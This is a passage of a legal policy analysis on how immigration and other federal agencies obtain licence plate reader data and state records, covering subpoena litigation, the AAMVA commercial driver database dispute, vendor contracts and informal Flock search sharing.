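
Nash found that ICE had no functional system for tracking its immigration subpoenas, so nobody can say how many it issued in total or how typical her sample is. She studied only subpoenas from Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people, so her dataset would exclude a demand from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) like the one to Delaware. Her article appeared in January 2025, before the second Trump administration's campaign against sanctuary laws began.

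An earlier round of the dispute helps explain why so few cities go to court. In early 2020 ICE sent subpoenas to New York City and Denver for information that their sanctuary policies protected. New York argued that the demands lacked a legitimate purpose, and Denver's officials refused to comply. The government asked judges to enforce the subpoenas. New York then turned over what ICE wanted, and Denver lost in court and complied without appealing. Nash writes that the cities seemed to conclude that resistance was futile. That was a reasonable conclusion under a test as generous to the government as the one Connolly applied.

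### Demands that name no target

Investigators sometimes want a list of people they have not yet identified. In *Peters v. United States* (1988) the Ninth Circuit held that the immigration subpoena statute does not authorise "a blanket John Doe subpoena", meaning one in a general investigation whose targets the government does not know. This may be the most useful limit on subpoenas for plate-reader data. A subpoena for every car that passed a particular food bank in March looks much more like the kind of demand the court rejected in *Peters* than does a subpoena for one car's movements, which has a target.

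The limit has weak points. Delaware invoked *Peters*, and Connolly assumed for the sake of argument that it was right but found it irrelevant because HSI had named the fifteen businesses. Yet the wage reports listed every employee of those businesses, and one of HSI's stated aims was to run their Social Security numbers through ICE's databases to find workers who might be in the country unlawfully. By naming the employers, the government obtained the names of workers it had not identified. An agent could try the same with plate data by naming a factory as the target and requesting all reads from the camera at its gate. A court might reject that as a workaround, particularly if the subpoena covered a public road that many other people used, but the agent could cite the Delaware opinion.

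### Subpoenas meant to force a change of policy

In June 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota quashed six grand jury subpoenas to state and local officials. Judges presume that grand jury subpoenas are proper. The Justice Department had served these on 20 January, while thousands of federal agents were carrying out an immigration operation in the state. They went to the offices of the governor, the attorney general and the mayors of Minneapolis and St Paul, and to the boards of the state's two largest counties. The subpoenas sought almost every record about federal immigration enforcement since the start of 2025, including internal messages, training material and responses to requests for help.

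The order by Judge Patrick Schiltz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026) starts from the rule that a court may quash a grand jury subpoena if its dominant purpose is improper, even if it also has valid purposes. The parties seeking to quash the subpoenas had to overcome a presumption of proper purpose. Schiltz found that they had done so, mainly by citing the administration's public statements.

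A week before the subpoenas arrived, President Trump posted that a "DAY OF RECKONING & RETRIBUTION" was coming to Minnesota. On 16 January someone leaked word of the investigation to the press, and the same day the White House published an article about the consequences of the state's "sanctuary" defiance. Four days after the subpoenas, Attorney General Pamela Bondi wrote to the governor demanding that Minnesota repeal its sanctuary policies and hand over its voter rolls and its records on Medicaid and food assistance.

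The Justice Department said it was investigating possible crimes such as concealing immigrants and obstructing federal officers. When Schiltz asked it to support this claim, it gave four examples and withdrew a fifth for which it could find no source. Two of the four involved members of the Minneapolis City Council, which had received no subpoena. In the other two, counties had told their staff to refer agents to supervisors or lawyers, and Schiltz saw nothing unlawful in that. He concluded that the department had issued the subpoenas "to harass, coerce, and retaliate". He reasoned that because the federal government may not order a state to help enforce immigration law, it also may not use a criminal investigation to pressure the state into helping.

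Schiltz's order is the strongest example of the Tenth Amendment defeating a demand for records, but the result will be hard to repeat. The department's brief did not respond to the Tenth Amendment argument, so the judge did not have to weigh a serious defence. The evidence of motive was also unusually clear, and the records concerned the officials' own policy choices. By contrast, a subpoena for one suspect's plate reads would have an obvious use in an investigation, regardless of what the president had posted about the city.

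Delaware had also challenged the administration's motives, but unsuccessfully, partly because it objected to how vigorously the government was enforcing immigration law, and enforcing that law is a lawful purpose. The Minnesota officials showed that the government was trying to make them change their own policies, which the Constitution does not allow. A city that wants to rely on Schiltz's reasoning will need evidence that the government is trying to make it change its policies.

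The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Court Strikes Down Subpoenas of Minnesota Officials on Anti-Commandeering Grounds* agreed with the ruling and expected an appeal. The Eleventh Circuit may reach a related question first, because the government has appealed an Atlanta federal court's decision of 7 July 2026 to quash a grand jury subpoena to Fulton County's elections board (U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2026)).

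### Colorado and the choice to comply early

In Colorado the governor wanted to comply, whereas every case so far began with an agency's refusal. On 24 April 2025 ICE subpoenaed the state's labor department for information about 35 people who were sponsoring immigrant children who had arrived without their parents. ICE wanted their addresses, telephone numbers, employers, unemployment claims and records of sick and family leave, and said it was checking that the children were safe. Colorado law forbids state officials to give personal information to federal immigration authorities except for a criminal investigation or to comply with a subpoena issued by a court.

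Governor Jared Polis directed staff to comply with the subpoena. Scott Moss, who ran the department's labor standards division, sued him in state court. In June 2025 Judge A. Bruce Jones barred Polis from ordering Moss or his staff to answer the subpoena, because it did not appear to be part of a criminal investigation. Jones said he would not stop the governor from responding in some other way, Colorado Newsline reported: "I'm enjoining the governor from requiring that they do it." Other state employees with access to the same records remained free to send them, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Colorado governor from forcing some staff to aid ICE subpoena* (2025).

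Polis later changed his position and asked Jones to block the disclosure permanently and close the case, but the judge refused. On 13 March 2026, ICE issued a new subpoena for the same kinds of information about 13 people, ten of them from the original list. It described a criminal investigation into human trafficking. In April, Jones again barred Polis from ordering staff to comply. The Colorado Sun's *Judge again bars Gov. Polis from ordering Colorado state employees to respond* (2026) reports that Jones thought ICE was "papering over the flaw in the prior subpoena", and asked why an agency worried about child trafficking would wait almost a year to say so. He declined to bar compliance with future subpoenas.

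These orders rest on Colorado law and apply only until a federal court steps in. ICE never asked a court to enforce the 2025 subpoena, according to Colorado Politics (2026). It would have had a good chance of succeeding, because the subpoena named its targets and a federal judge would have applied Connolly's test instead of Jones's. Jones looked closely at whether the stated purpose was genuine. The federal test gives an agency's stated purpose the benefit of the doubt and accepts a civil investigation as readily as a criminal one.

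The period between the arrival of a subpoena and a court order is more important than the litigation suggests, because a custodian that complies then gives up information that the issuing agency might never have gone to court to get. Colorado agencies received at least nine ICE subpoenas between mid-February and mid-July 2025, according to a Colorado Sun report cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Colorado state employees sue Gov Polis to challenge order to comply*. The state's labor department complied with three that year, including one that its officials later admitted they should have rejected (The Denver Post, 2026).

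Colorado has since tried to make it riskier for officials to comply before a court has reviewed a request. According to *State Government and Immigration* (King, 2026), a 2026 law creates new penalties and training on the disclosure of personal information. Such a law can deter an official from answering an informal request or a subpoena that no court has reviewed. But penalising an official for obeying a valid federal subpoena would invite the preemption argument that succeeded against Oregon.

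### Whether a demand for information is commandeering

Robert Mikos, a law professor, argued in *Can the States Keep Secrets From the Federal Government?* (2012) that courts have been too quick to let federal demands override state secrecy. States gather information for their own purposes, using their own staff and money. When the federal government compels a state to hand the information over, Mikos argues, it forces the state's investigators to work for federal ends, much as the gun law in *Printz* did with police chiefs. Residents may also stop trusting the state with information, and may blame it for a choice federal officials made.

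Bridget Fahey's *Data Federalism* (2022) argues more broadly that governments now trade and pool data about individuals as a source of power, and that courts should adapt the rules against commandeering and coercion to protect it. Her argument fits license plate readers well, because an immigration agency could not easily build for itself the records that a city's camera network collects.

The Supreme Court has left room for these arguments because it did not decide in *Printz* whether Congress may require states merely to provide information. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, gave the example of requiring police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

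The main reply is that a subpoena treats a state like any other witness. Employers, banks and landlords must all produce relevant records, and *Murphy* left Congress free to regulate states and private parties even-handedly. On this view, having to search its files is an ordinary burden on a state that holds evidence. The reply is strong when the demand covers existing records, especially license plate reads, because private companies collect them too.

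Mikos's point about trust also needs better evidence than Delaware offered. Connolly considered it only as a question of burden, and employers were a poor example because the law requires them to file. A state could make a stronger case by showing that applications had fallen for a service people can avoid, such as a driving licence or a public clinic. Drivers on a public road have no comparable choice, so a city would struggle to show that subpoenas for plate reads would damage its camera programme.

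The reply is weaker when the federal government asks for work instead of records. A law requiring every police department to send its plate reads to ICE each night would impose a continuing duty on public bodies alone, and would look much like the scheme in *Printz*. A subpoena ordering a police department to run a new face-recognition search on a photograph, or to add a plate to its hot list and report the next sighting, would also require officers to investigate for ICE. The department would have a simpler objection too. The immigration statute lets immigration officers demand "books, papers, and documents", and a match the software has not yet produced is none of these.

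## Demands served on vendors and shared databases

When a city stores its licence plate reads on a vendor's servers, the city and the vendor are both custodians of the data. An immigration officer who expects the police department to resist a subpoena can serve it on the vendor instead, and the vendor then decides whether to fight it. The same problem arises when several states contribute to a shared database run by one organisation.

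### Why a company is easier to reach

A vendor cannot invoke the anticommandeering rule against a federal immigration subpoena, because the rule protects only governments and Congress may regulate private businesses directly. A state law ordering the vendor to refuse may not help, because the immigration subpoena statute applies to private actors, as *Murphy* requires of a federal law that preempts state law. A judge could therefore set the state law aside, much as the Ninth Circuit set aside Oregon's. The vendor can still raise ordinary objections, such as irrelevance or excessive breadth.

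A vendor has less reason than the city to raise legal objections to a demand for records. If it refuses, it pays its own lawyers and risks contempt if it loses, while the records describe the city's residents, not the vendor's staff or customers. It may also sell to the federal government. Cities can cancel their contracts with a vendor that gives in too easily, but only if they find out.

A city may not learn that its vendor has received a demand, because agencies often ask the recipient to keep it secret. An immigration officer's request for secrecy normally has no legal force by itself, so the vendor may tell its customer. Under the Stored Communications Act, however, a judge can forbid a provider to tell anyone if notice would endanger someone or jeopardise an investigation. If the vendor stays silent for either reason, the city loses its chance to object. Federal courts can quash a subpoena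 that demands protected material, and they will generally hear a third party that has its own right in the records. A city that owns its licence plate reads has a fair claim to such a right, but it has to get to court before the vendor complies.

### Seventeen million truck and bus drivers

The Trump administration's attempt in 2026 to obtain a national file on commercial drivers shows how much depends on who holds the data. Congress ordered the creation of the Commercial Driver's License Information System in 1986 because truck drivers were getting licences from several states and spreading their traffic violations across them. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a nonprofit whose members are the states' licensing officials, has run the database since 1988. Its short record on each driver contains a name, date of birth, sex, licence number, Social Security number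 or substitute, and the state that has the full file.

According to the State of Illinois et al.'s *Brief in Support of Movant States' Motion to Quash Subpoena* (2026), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the Transportation Department's trucking regulator, asked AAMVA on 25 June for every record from the previous five years, about 17 million. It had never before asked for any part of the database in bulk. AAMVA replied that its contract gave FMCSA no right to the records, and asked which agencies would use them and for what. FMCSA answered only in general terms, saying it would use them to oversee licensing.

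At a meeting on 23 July, FMCSA officials threatened to cancel all of AAMVA's federal grants and contracts unless it said by the next day whether it would comply. On 24 July, AAMVA agreed to hand over the records around 17 August. It asked the Transportation Department to confirm in writing that AAMVA was acting on the department's instructions, which might have protected AAMVA from lawsuits, but the department never did.

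AAMVA wrote to the states on 27 July, three days after it had agreed. The next day, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) served AAMVA with an "Immigration Enforcement Subpoena" for the same records. DHS soon withdrew it, and FMCSA staff explained that the two agencies had coordinated their demands and that AAMVA was cooperating. Many states then objected. On 7 August AAMVA told FMCSA that its board would consider letting each state decide whether to release its records.

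FMCSA called the delay unacceptable. On 11 August it gave AAMVA until 17 August to produce everything or lose its federal money, including about $10 million that paid for the database. DHS served a second subpoena the same day, due at 8 a.m. on the 17th. According to the State of Illinois et al.'s *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the threat was so powerful because federal law requires states to check the database before they issue a commercial licence, so closing it would have stopped commercial licensing nationwide.

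AAMVA did not ask a court to quash the subpoena. CCJ's *FMCSA, states trade blows over feds' access to 17M CDL records* (2026) reports that AAMVA told the judge it took no view on most of the legal issues. It may have been less willing to fight than another custodian because it depended on federal money, answered to 51 licensing authorities that disagreed with one another, and faced possible lawsuits whether or not it complied. On 13 August, more than twenty states and the District of Columbia filed two cases in a federal court in Virginia, one against the Transportation Department and AAMVA and the other against the DHS subpoena. Judge Anthony Trenga paused the first demand that day and the subpoena the next.

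Had AAMVA kept quiet in July, the states might have learned of the transfer only after it had happened.

### The judge's reasons

On 20 August Trenga issued a temporary restraining order that barred AAMVA from transferring the suing states' records and barred the federal agencies from punishing AAMVA or those states for refusing to provide them. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) gives several grounds, each based on his prediction that the states would probably win.

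Trenga first considered who owned the records. The Transportation Department had stated in 2005 that FMCSA did not control them, and in May 2026 that each state owned its own. The 1986 law requires the Transportation Secretary to consult the states in running the system, and the administration did not dispute that it had consulted nobody. It argued that a request for data was too loosely connected with running the system to trigger the duty. Trenga answered that the states had supplied the records on the understanding that they would keep ownership and that only they could add, change or delete entries, so FMCSA could not make itself the keeper of the records without consulting them.

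The second ground was the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Reno v. Condon*. It allows the release of Social Security numbers and other highly restricted details for only four purposes, one of which is use by a government agency "in carrying out its functions". FMCSA relied on that exception, but its lawyers could not tell the judge what the file would newly allow it to do. The agency could already look up individual drivers and audit the states' own files, and had done so for decades. FMCSA also admitted that it meant to pass the records to DHS for immigration enforcement, and Trenga held that the exception did not let one agency collect data for another agency's functions.

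The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs the files that federal agencies keep on individuals, was a third ground. An agency must publish a notice before it creates a new system of records, may keep only the information it needs, and may not disclose a person's record to another agency without consent unless an exception applies. Trenga thought the demand probably broke all three rules. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover many of the people immigration officers are looking for. It helped here because the administration wanted everyone's record, and most of the drivers were probably citizens.

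He also found the demand arbitrary, because FMCSA had given no real explanation and had ignored the harm of exposing 17 million people's details. He inferred that the agencies wanted the file largely for immigration enforcement, which is not FMCSA's job.

The fourth ground was the Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions to federal grants only if states can see what they are agreeing to. States that do not take part in the licence database can lose up to eight percent of certain highway funds, but neither the law nor FMCSA's published policy stated that taking part also meant giving up custody of their records. Lastly, Illinois, California, Maine and the District of Columbia had contracts that restricted what AAMVA could do with their data, and AAMVA conceded that complying could breach those contracts.

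Few of these grounds would help a city if a private vendor stores its plate reads. No federal statute requires anyone to consult cities about such data. The driver privacy law covers information from state motor vehicle departments, so it probably does not protect a camera's record of a passing plate until someone matches the plate to the owner's registration. The Privacy Act would limit a federal agency that wanted to copy a whole vendor database, but it would not stop an officer from seeking one car's movements. The city would have to rely mostly on its contract and on the ordinary objections to a subpoena.

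According to CCJ, FMCSA argued that its contract with AAMVA reserved a right to obtain information and share it with law enforcement. In the order, Trenga read the published policy as offering other agencies "access to" the data, not custody of it. That distinction does carry over to city systems, where a federal officer who may look up one plate has no automatic right to download the whole system. A vendor contract that promises "access" without saying which kind could lead to the same dispute.

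### The injunction and the appeal

Trenga granted a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on 17 September. It blocks the demand and stops the administration from ending more than $10 million in funding if AAMVA refuses, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Secures Preliminary Injunction Blocking Trump Administration's Unlawful Demand* (2026). On 8 October the administration appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, and asked for a stay. The Oregon Department of Justice's running chronology of the case, *Unlawful Demand for Commercial Driver License Data* (2026), ends with that appeal and lists no ruling on it.

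The administration's main argument for a stay is that Trenga had no power to hear the case, as Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Pause Order Blocking Demand For Driver Data* reports. Courts can review only an agency's final action, and FMCSA had earlier argued that its letter only contemplated future steps and that, if the letter was final, only an appeals court could review it. Trenga thought the letter was final because FMCSA had made its decision, set a date and named the penalty. He also thought it was not a formal order that goes straight to an appeals court, because FMCSA had held no proceeding and compiled no record.

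The states may have more trouble showing that they need an early injunction to prevent irreparable harm. In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit threw out an order that had limited access to Social Security data by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. A divided court found that the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer such harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The administration can argue that the privacy injury to truck drivers is no more irreparable than the one claimed in that case.

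This case differs from the earlier one in two ways. The Social Security Administration already held the data then, whereas AAMVA's records would pass into federal custody for the first time. Trenga also found a harm unrelated to privacy, the collapse of commercial licensing if FMCSA carried out its threat. The Fourth Circuit could doubt the privacy harm and still leave the ban on cutting off funding in place.

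The DHS subpoena is the harder problem for the states in the long run. Immigration enforcement is plainly among DHS's functions, so much of Trenga's reasoning on the driver privacy law does not apply. In their brief, the states rely instead on the rule against "John Doe" subpoenas, which the Ninth Circuit set out in *Peters*. They argue that a demand for data on 17 million people, nearly all unknown to DHS, is the clearest possible example. *Peters* does not bind a Virginia court, but few demands would fit it better. The states also argue that DHS issued the subpoena in bad faith, to help FMCSA enforce its own demand. On 20 August Trenga gave AAMVA more time to respond, and Oregon's chronology lists no ruling on whether to quash the subpoena.

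Drivers have had little say. In September the American Federation of Teachers, some of whose members need commercial licences for their jobs, asked to join the case against FMCSA, according to *State of Illinois v. Dep't of Transportation* (2026), a page by Public Citizen, which represents the union. If the court agrees, a settlement between the governments would not necessarily end the case.

### Food stamps and Medicaid

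The Agriculture Department had tried a similar approach with food stamps a year earlier. States run the programme and pay private companies to process the benefit cards, and in May 2025 the department announced that it would collect recipients' data through those companies. It later demanded names, Social Security numbers and addresses from the states and threatened to withhold the money that helps them run the programme. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia asked a court in San Francisco to intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) protected all of them except Nevada.

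Judge Maxine Chesney followed it with a preliminary injunction in October. The food stamp statute lets states release applicants' information only for limited purposes, mostly related to the programme, and the department planned to share the data more widely. In December Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins again threatened to withhold funds from states that refused to provide the data. On 26 February 2026 the judge partly granted the states' request to enforce or expand the injunction.

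A threat to cut funding needs no judge's approval in advance and can produce data faster than a subpoena. But the threat itself must be lawful, and courts have been fairly quick to stop threats that Congress never authorised. The states in both cases sued before giving anything up. A city with a smaller legal department, or a vendor whose only interest in the dispute is its revenue, might have handed over the data instead.

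States already send Medicaid enrollees' details to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which pays much of the cost and checks for fraud. In June 2025 that agency gave DHS data on enrollees from several states, and in July it agreed to let ICE search records covering tens of millions of people. Twenty states sued. On 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria, also in San Francisco, temporarily barred the sharing and use of those states' data for immigration enforcement. He found that the agencies had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning their longstanding policy against such sharing, but he did not hold that the sharing was inherently illegal.

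The agencies then produced explanations, and on 29 December Chhabria allowed part of the sharing. DHS could receive basic details such as addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth and immigration status for people in the country unlawfully. He continued to block the sharing of health information and of data on citizens and permanent residents, because the new policy was too vague about them.

The Medicaid states had a much weaker position than the states in the drivers' case, because a federal statute, 8 U.S.C. § 1360(b), directs federal agencies to give immigration authorities information from their own records on the identity and location of noncitizens. No comparable statute requires states to do so. When a state sends a federal agency a copy of its data for one purpose, the copy becomes subject to a disclosure rule that did not apply while only the state had it. Once FMCSA held the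 drivers' file, DHS could have claimed its immigration data under the same section, which may be why the difference between looking up drivers' records and taking them mattered so much to both sides.

### The rights of the person in the record

A driver whose movements a vendor has stored may have a constitutional claim even if the vendor does not want to resist a demand for the data. For decades, the third-party doctrine defeated almost all such claims over records a person had given to someone else. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer takes the risk that the bank will pass on his cheques and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a caller dials. Police could therefore get such records with a subpoena, and the customer had no constitutional claim.

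*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a man convicted of robbing electronics shops. Investigators had obtained almost 13,000 location points from his phone, covering 127 days, with a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court held that he had not shared this information voluntarily in any meaningful sense, because a phone reports its position to the network without the user doing anything and few people can live without one. It also rejected the argument that a subpoena's lower standard should apply. If a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in records that a company holds, the government generally needs a warrant. But the majority kept the decision narrow and said it did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

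*Chatrie v. United States* tested whether a reasonable expectation of privacy covers even brief location tracking. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first returned 19 anonymous accounts from within 150 metres of the building. Detectives then asked for two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.

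The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Chatrie on 29 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion found an intrusion "even though for only a limited time, and from a third-party tech company", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The justices left lower courts to consider whether the warrant had rested on probable cause and described its target specifically enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026). Those requirements are hard to meet for a warrant that begins with everyone near a building.

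*Chatrie* removes one argument for warrantless access to plate reads held by a vendor, that drivers lose their privacy once the vendor has the data. It leaves open the argument from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), an older precedent about drivers on public roads, and trial judges in Oklahoma and Alabama disagreed about that argument. If the Oklahoma view prevails, an immigration officer could not use a subpoena alone to get a month of one car's movements from a vendor, regardless of the vendor's or the city's position.

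Even then, the driver might get little from winning. Nobody has to tell him about the subpoena, and he would usually learn of it only if the government used the data against him. He could ask the judge in a criminal trial to exclude the evidence, but he generally could not do so in a deportation hearing, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that the exclusionary rule does not ordinarily apply there. Some courts make an exception for egregious violations. The constitutional protection is thus weakest in the proceedings that most sanctuary laws address.

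### Demands from another state

Nearly every state follows a uniform procedure when a lawyer needs evidence from another state for a civil case. The lawyer takes the out-of-state subpoena to a clerk in the county where the records are, the clerk issues a local subpoena on the same terms, and a local judge hears any objections under local law. In criminal cases, a judge in the requesting state certifies that a witness is needed, and a judge where the witness lives decides whether to order the witness to cooperate. An ordinary search warrant has no force of its own outside the state that issued it.

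Shield laws withdraw a state's help with certain out-of-state demands for information. At least eighteen states passed them after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022. California bars its court clerks from reissuing certain out-of-state subpoenas that seek information about abortion or gender-affirming care. It also bars communications companies headquartered in California from handing over records there when they know, or should know, that the demand concerns an abortion that was lawful in the state. An out-of-state warrant served on such a company must come with a sworn statement that the evidence is unrelated to an investigation of such an abortion.

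California wrote that company rule with its own technology firms in mind, and the rule does not cover out-of-state vendors such as Flock Safety, which is based in Atlanta. A Texas prosecutor who wanted a Californian city's license plate reads could try a court in Georgia, where California's clerks have no role. The prosecutor could also serve Flock in Texas, where it does business, and argue that a company within the court's reach must produce records it controls wherever they are. Courts disagree about how far that argument applies to a company that is not a party to the case. California would have trouble objecting in principle, because its own law requires out-of-state communications companies to answer Californian warrants for records stored elsewhere.

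A business presence in a state can make it harder to resist that state's demands for records. In 2023 the Texas attorney general demanded Seattle Children's Hospital's records on Texas children who had received gender-affirming care. Washington's shield law protected the hospital at home, but the hospital had registered to do business in Texas and contested the demand in a Texas court. In a 2024 settlement, Texas dropped the demand and the hospital gave up its registration. A plate-reader company with hundreds of police customers in Texas could hardly give up its own.

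Shield laws do not protect against federal subpoenas, and most cover only health care. A city worried about another state's immigration investigation therefore needs a separate rule, like Connecticut's restriction on sharing license plate data. Such rules bind the police department directly, but whether they also bind the vendor depends on the statute and the contract.

### What the vendor's contract allows

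Versions of Flock's standard terms that cities signed through 2025 give the customer ownership of the data and Flock a licence to use it to provide the service. A separate clause allows Flock to disclose footage to police, government officials or third parties when the law requires it. The clause also covers any disclosure that Flock believes in good faith is reasonably necessary to comply with legal process, enforce the agreement, deal with security or technical problems, or respond to an emergency.

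The good-faith standard matters more than the list, because a city that sued over a disclosure would have to show that Flock did not honestly believe it had to comply, not just that it was wrong to. The clause does not define "legal process", so an administrative subpoena that no judge has seen would probably qualify. A city could copy the narrower definition of a subpoena from Washington's statute into its contract. The emergency exception requires no document.

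The clause itself does not promise the customer notice. The terms' general confidentiality provision calls for reasonable notice before a party discloses the other's confidential information under a government order, but a city would have to argue that this provision covers footage too. A city with enough bargaining power can avoid that argument by requiring the vendor to forward every demand within a day unless a judge forbids it, withhold the data until a court orders production, and let the city's lawyers argue the case at the city's expense. Smaller cities often sign the standard form or buy through a purchasing agreement that another government negotiated.

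A vendor must obey a valid order whatever its contract says, because two parties cannot agree between themselves to keep evidence from a court. The contracts in the drivers' case helped four of the plaintiffs because the FMCSA demand probably had no lawful basis. A good contract gives the city time and a hearing. Under the standard terms, by contrast, the vendor could answer an immigration subpoena for a month of one car's movements the same afternoon, and the city might never see the request.

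## Shared search networks that need no legal order

An immigration officer does not need a subpoena for a city's licence plate records if a police officer elsewhere can search them and is willing to do it as a favour. A court ruling that blocks a subpoena therefore changes little if the immigration officer can get the same record by email. For part of 2025, some federal agents could run searches themselves. Between May and August, Border Patrol agents ran thousands of searches that included plate readers in Washington State, without asking a judge. By contrast, ICE's investigative branch, HSI, waited more than a year for Delaware's wage reports.

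### How a nationwide search works

Each Flock customer's network consists of its cameras and its account on the company's software. The cameras send their pictures to Flock's central database, where an officer can search by plate number or by features such as a car's colour, a roof rack or a broken window. According to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, a department can keep its data to itself, share with named agencies one at a time, or open its network to police customers across the state, within a chosen distance or nationwide. Businesses can also let police search their cameras, as Home Depot and Lowe's do.

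Flock's system requires a reason for each search and logs it. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches of 89 networks each, covering roughly the previous day, and typed "ICE" as the reason. Flock listed the searches in the sheriff's Organization Audit, a monthly report of searches by a department's own staff. At least ten other Washington agencies had them in their Network Audits, which list searches by outsiders. Both reports show the user, time, plate and reason for each search, but not the result.

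A search is logged in the networks it covers, so one small city's logs can show searches by police across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* drew on logs that researchers obtained through a public records request to the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs included more than 4,000 lookups that local and state officers made at the federal government's request, as an informal favour to it, or with a possible immigration focus. Officers gave reasons such as "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT".

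That figure is rough. Some of the officers worked in places that allow such help, and the word "ICE" does not show whether a case was civil or criminal. But the count also leaves out every officer who typed something less revealing.

### Three ways into Washington's cameras

In July 2025 the University of Washington researchers sent public records requests to 48 Washington agencies that used Flock and received records from more than 30. They compared the agencies' sharing settings with the searches in their audits and found three ways immigration agencies had accessed the data.

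| Route | How it worked | What the 2025 records showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Front door" | A department switched on direct sharing with Border Patrol | At least 8 agencies did so |
| "Back door" | Border Patrol searched a network that had not explicitly authorised it | At least 10 police departments were affected |
| "Side door" | An officer with access searched on a federal agency's behalf | Yakima County ran the two "ICE" searches, and police elsewhere ran thousands with similar reasons, which appeared in 19 agencies' audits |

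Back-door access, in which an agency searches cameras without being on the department's sharing list, is the hardest to explain. Renton's list included no federal agency and no organisation outside Washington, yet Border Patrol users searched its cameras in June 2025. A department can turn on Flock's nationwide lookup feature by ticking one box, and the records did not show which departments had done so. Some may have opened their cameras to the whole country without realising that this included federal agents.

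Journalists in Colorado found similar access in August 2025. Flock attributed it to a previously undisclosed pilot programme in which Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, asked departments for direct sharing and many agreed. 404 Media concluded instead that CBP could in effect search the entire national network. The Washington records do not show which account is right.

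Only the audits from the Olympia police, the Mount Vernon police and the Kittitas County sheriff showed no immigration-related searches by anyone. The UW Center for Human Rights suggests this is because they shared data only within Washington, but that can't be the whole explanation. Renton and Prosser also listed no organisations outside the state, yet Border Patrol searched both agencies' data. Kittitas did list out-of-state organisations, and it supplied only one month of audits.

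With side-door access, the federal agent needs no account because a local officer runs the search. According to a local blog that the study cites, HSI agents and others emailed police mailing lists in June 2025 to ask for Flock searches, and officers in several western Washington jurisdictions ran them. The researchers considered the Yakima County searches almost certain violations of the Keep Washington Working Act. Searches run for HSI are harder to judge because the agency also investigates crimes such as drug trafficking, although the administration had reportedly moved about 90 percent of HSI's investigators to deportation work.

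Police elsewhere may be able to help ICE without breaking any law that applies to them. ICE has signed cooperative agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), and Florida requires sheriffs who run county jails to sign one. A Florida deputy's nationwide search for ICE can return license plate reads from a city whose own officers are prohibited from running the same search.

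Other local policies are just as vulnerable. In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, ran a nationwide camera search and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered cameras in Prosser and Yakima, Washington. A Texas subpoena to the Prosser police would have needed a Washington court's help, but nobody in Washington had to approve the search.

ICE can also get local cameras to watch for a car. Departments that use Flock commonly compare their license plate reads with hot lists from the FBI's national crime database. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, only ICE can add entries to one of these lists, "Immigration Violator". Flock told the group that the FBI does not see the alerts local departments receive, so ICE would probably learn of a sighting only if a local officer passed it on.

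### Who notices a violation

An audit log protects a city only if someone reads it. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused to give the researchers their Network Audits, arguing that reports their staff had never reviewed were not public records. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run an audit report, so none existed. Whether or not these replies were legally correct, they suggest that the six cities were not using Flock's reports to check who searched their cameras.

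A state can audit data sharing itself. Illinois requires police from other states to declare in writing that they won't use its plate data for abortion or immigration enforcement. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that his office's audit had found that Flock gave CBP access to Illinois data in breach of state law. Flock then paused its federal pilot programmes. The audit is a useful model because it examined the conduct of both the vendor and the police. A department that checked only its own sharing list might have missed CBP's access, as Renton's list shows.

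Laws without that kind of checking have been less effective. California forbids police to share plate data with out-of-state agencies, and its attorney general sued El Cajon in October 2025 over such sharing. Virginia allows police to use plate readers only to investigate certain crimes. The UW Center for Human Rights cites research suggesting that police regularly violate the California, Virginia and Illinois laws.

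Washington had no plate-reader law when the researchers did their work. Its 2026 act places duties on vendors that close the front and back doors fairly directly, and its ban on immigration uses covers the side door. But an officer who enters a plausible purpose and a real case number would leave a log entry that looks lawful.

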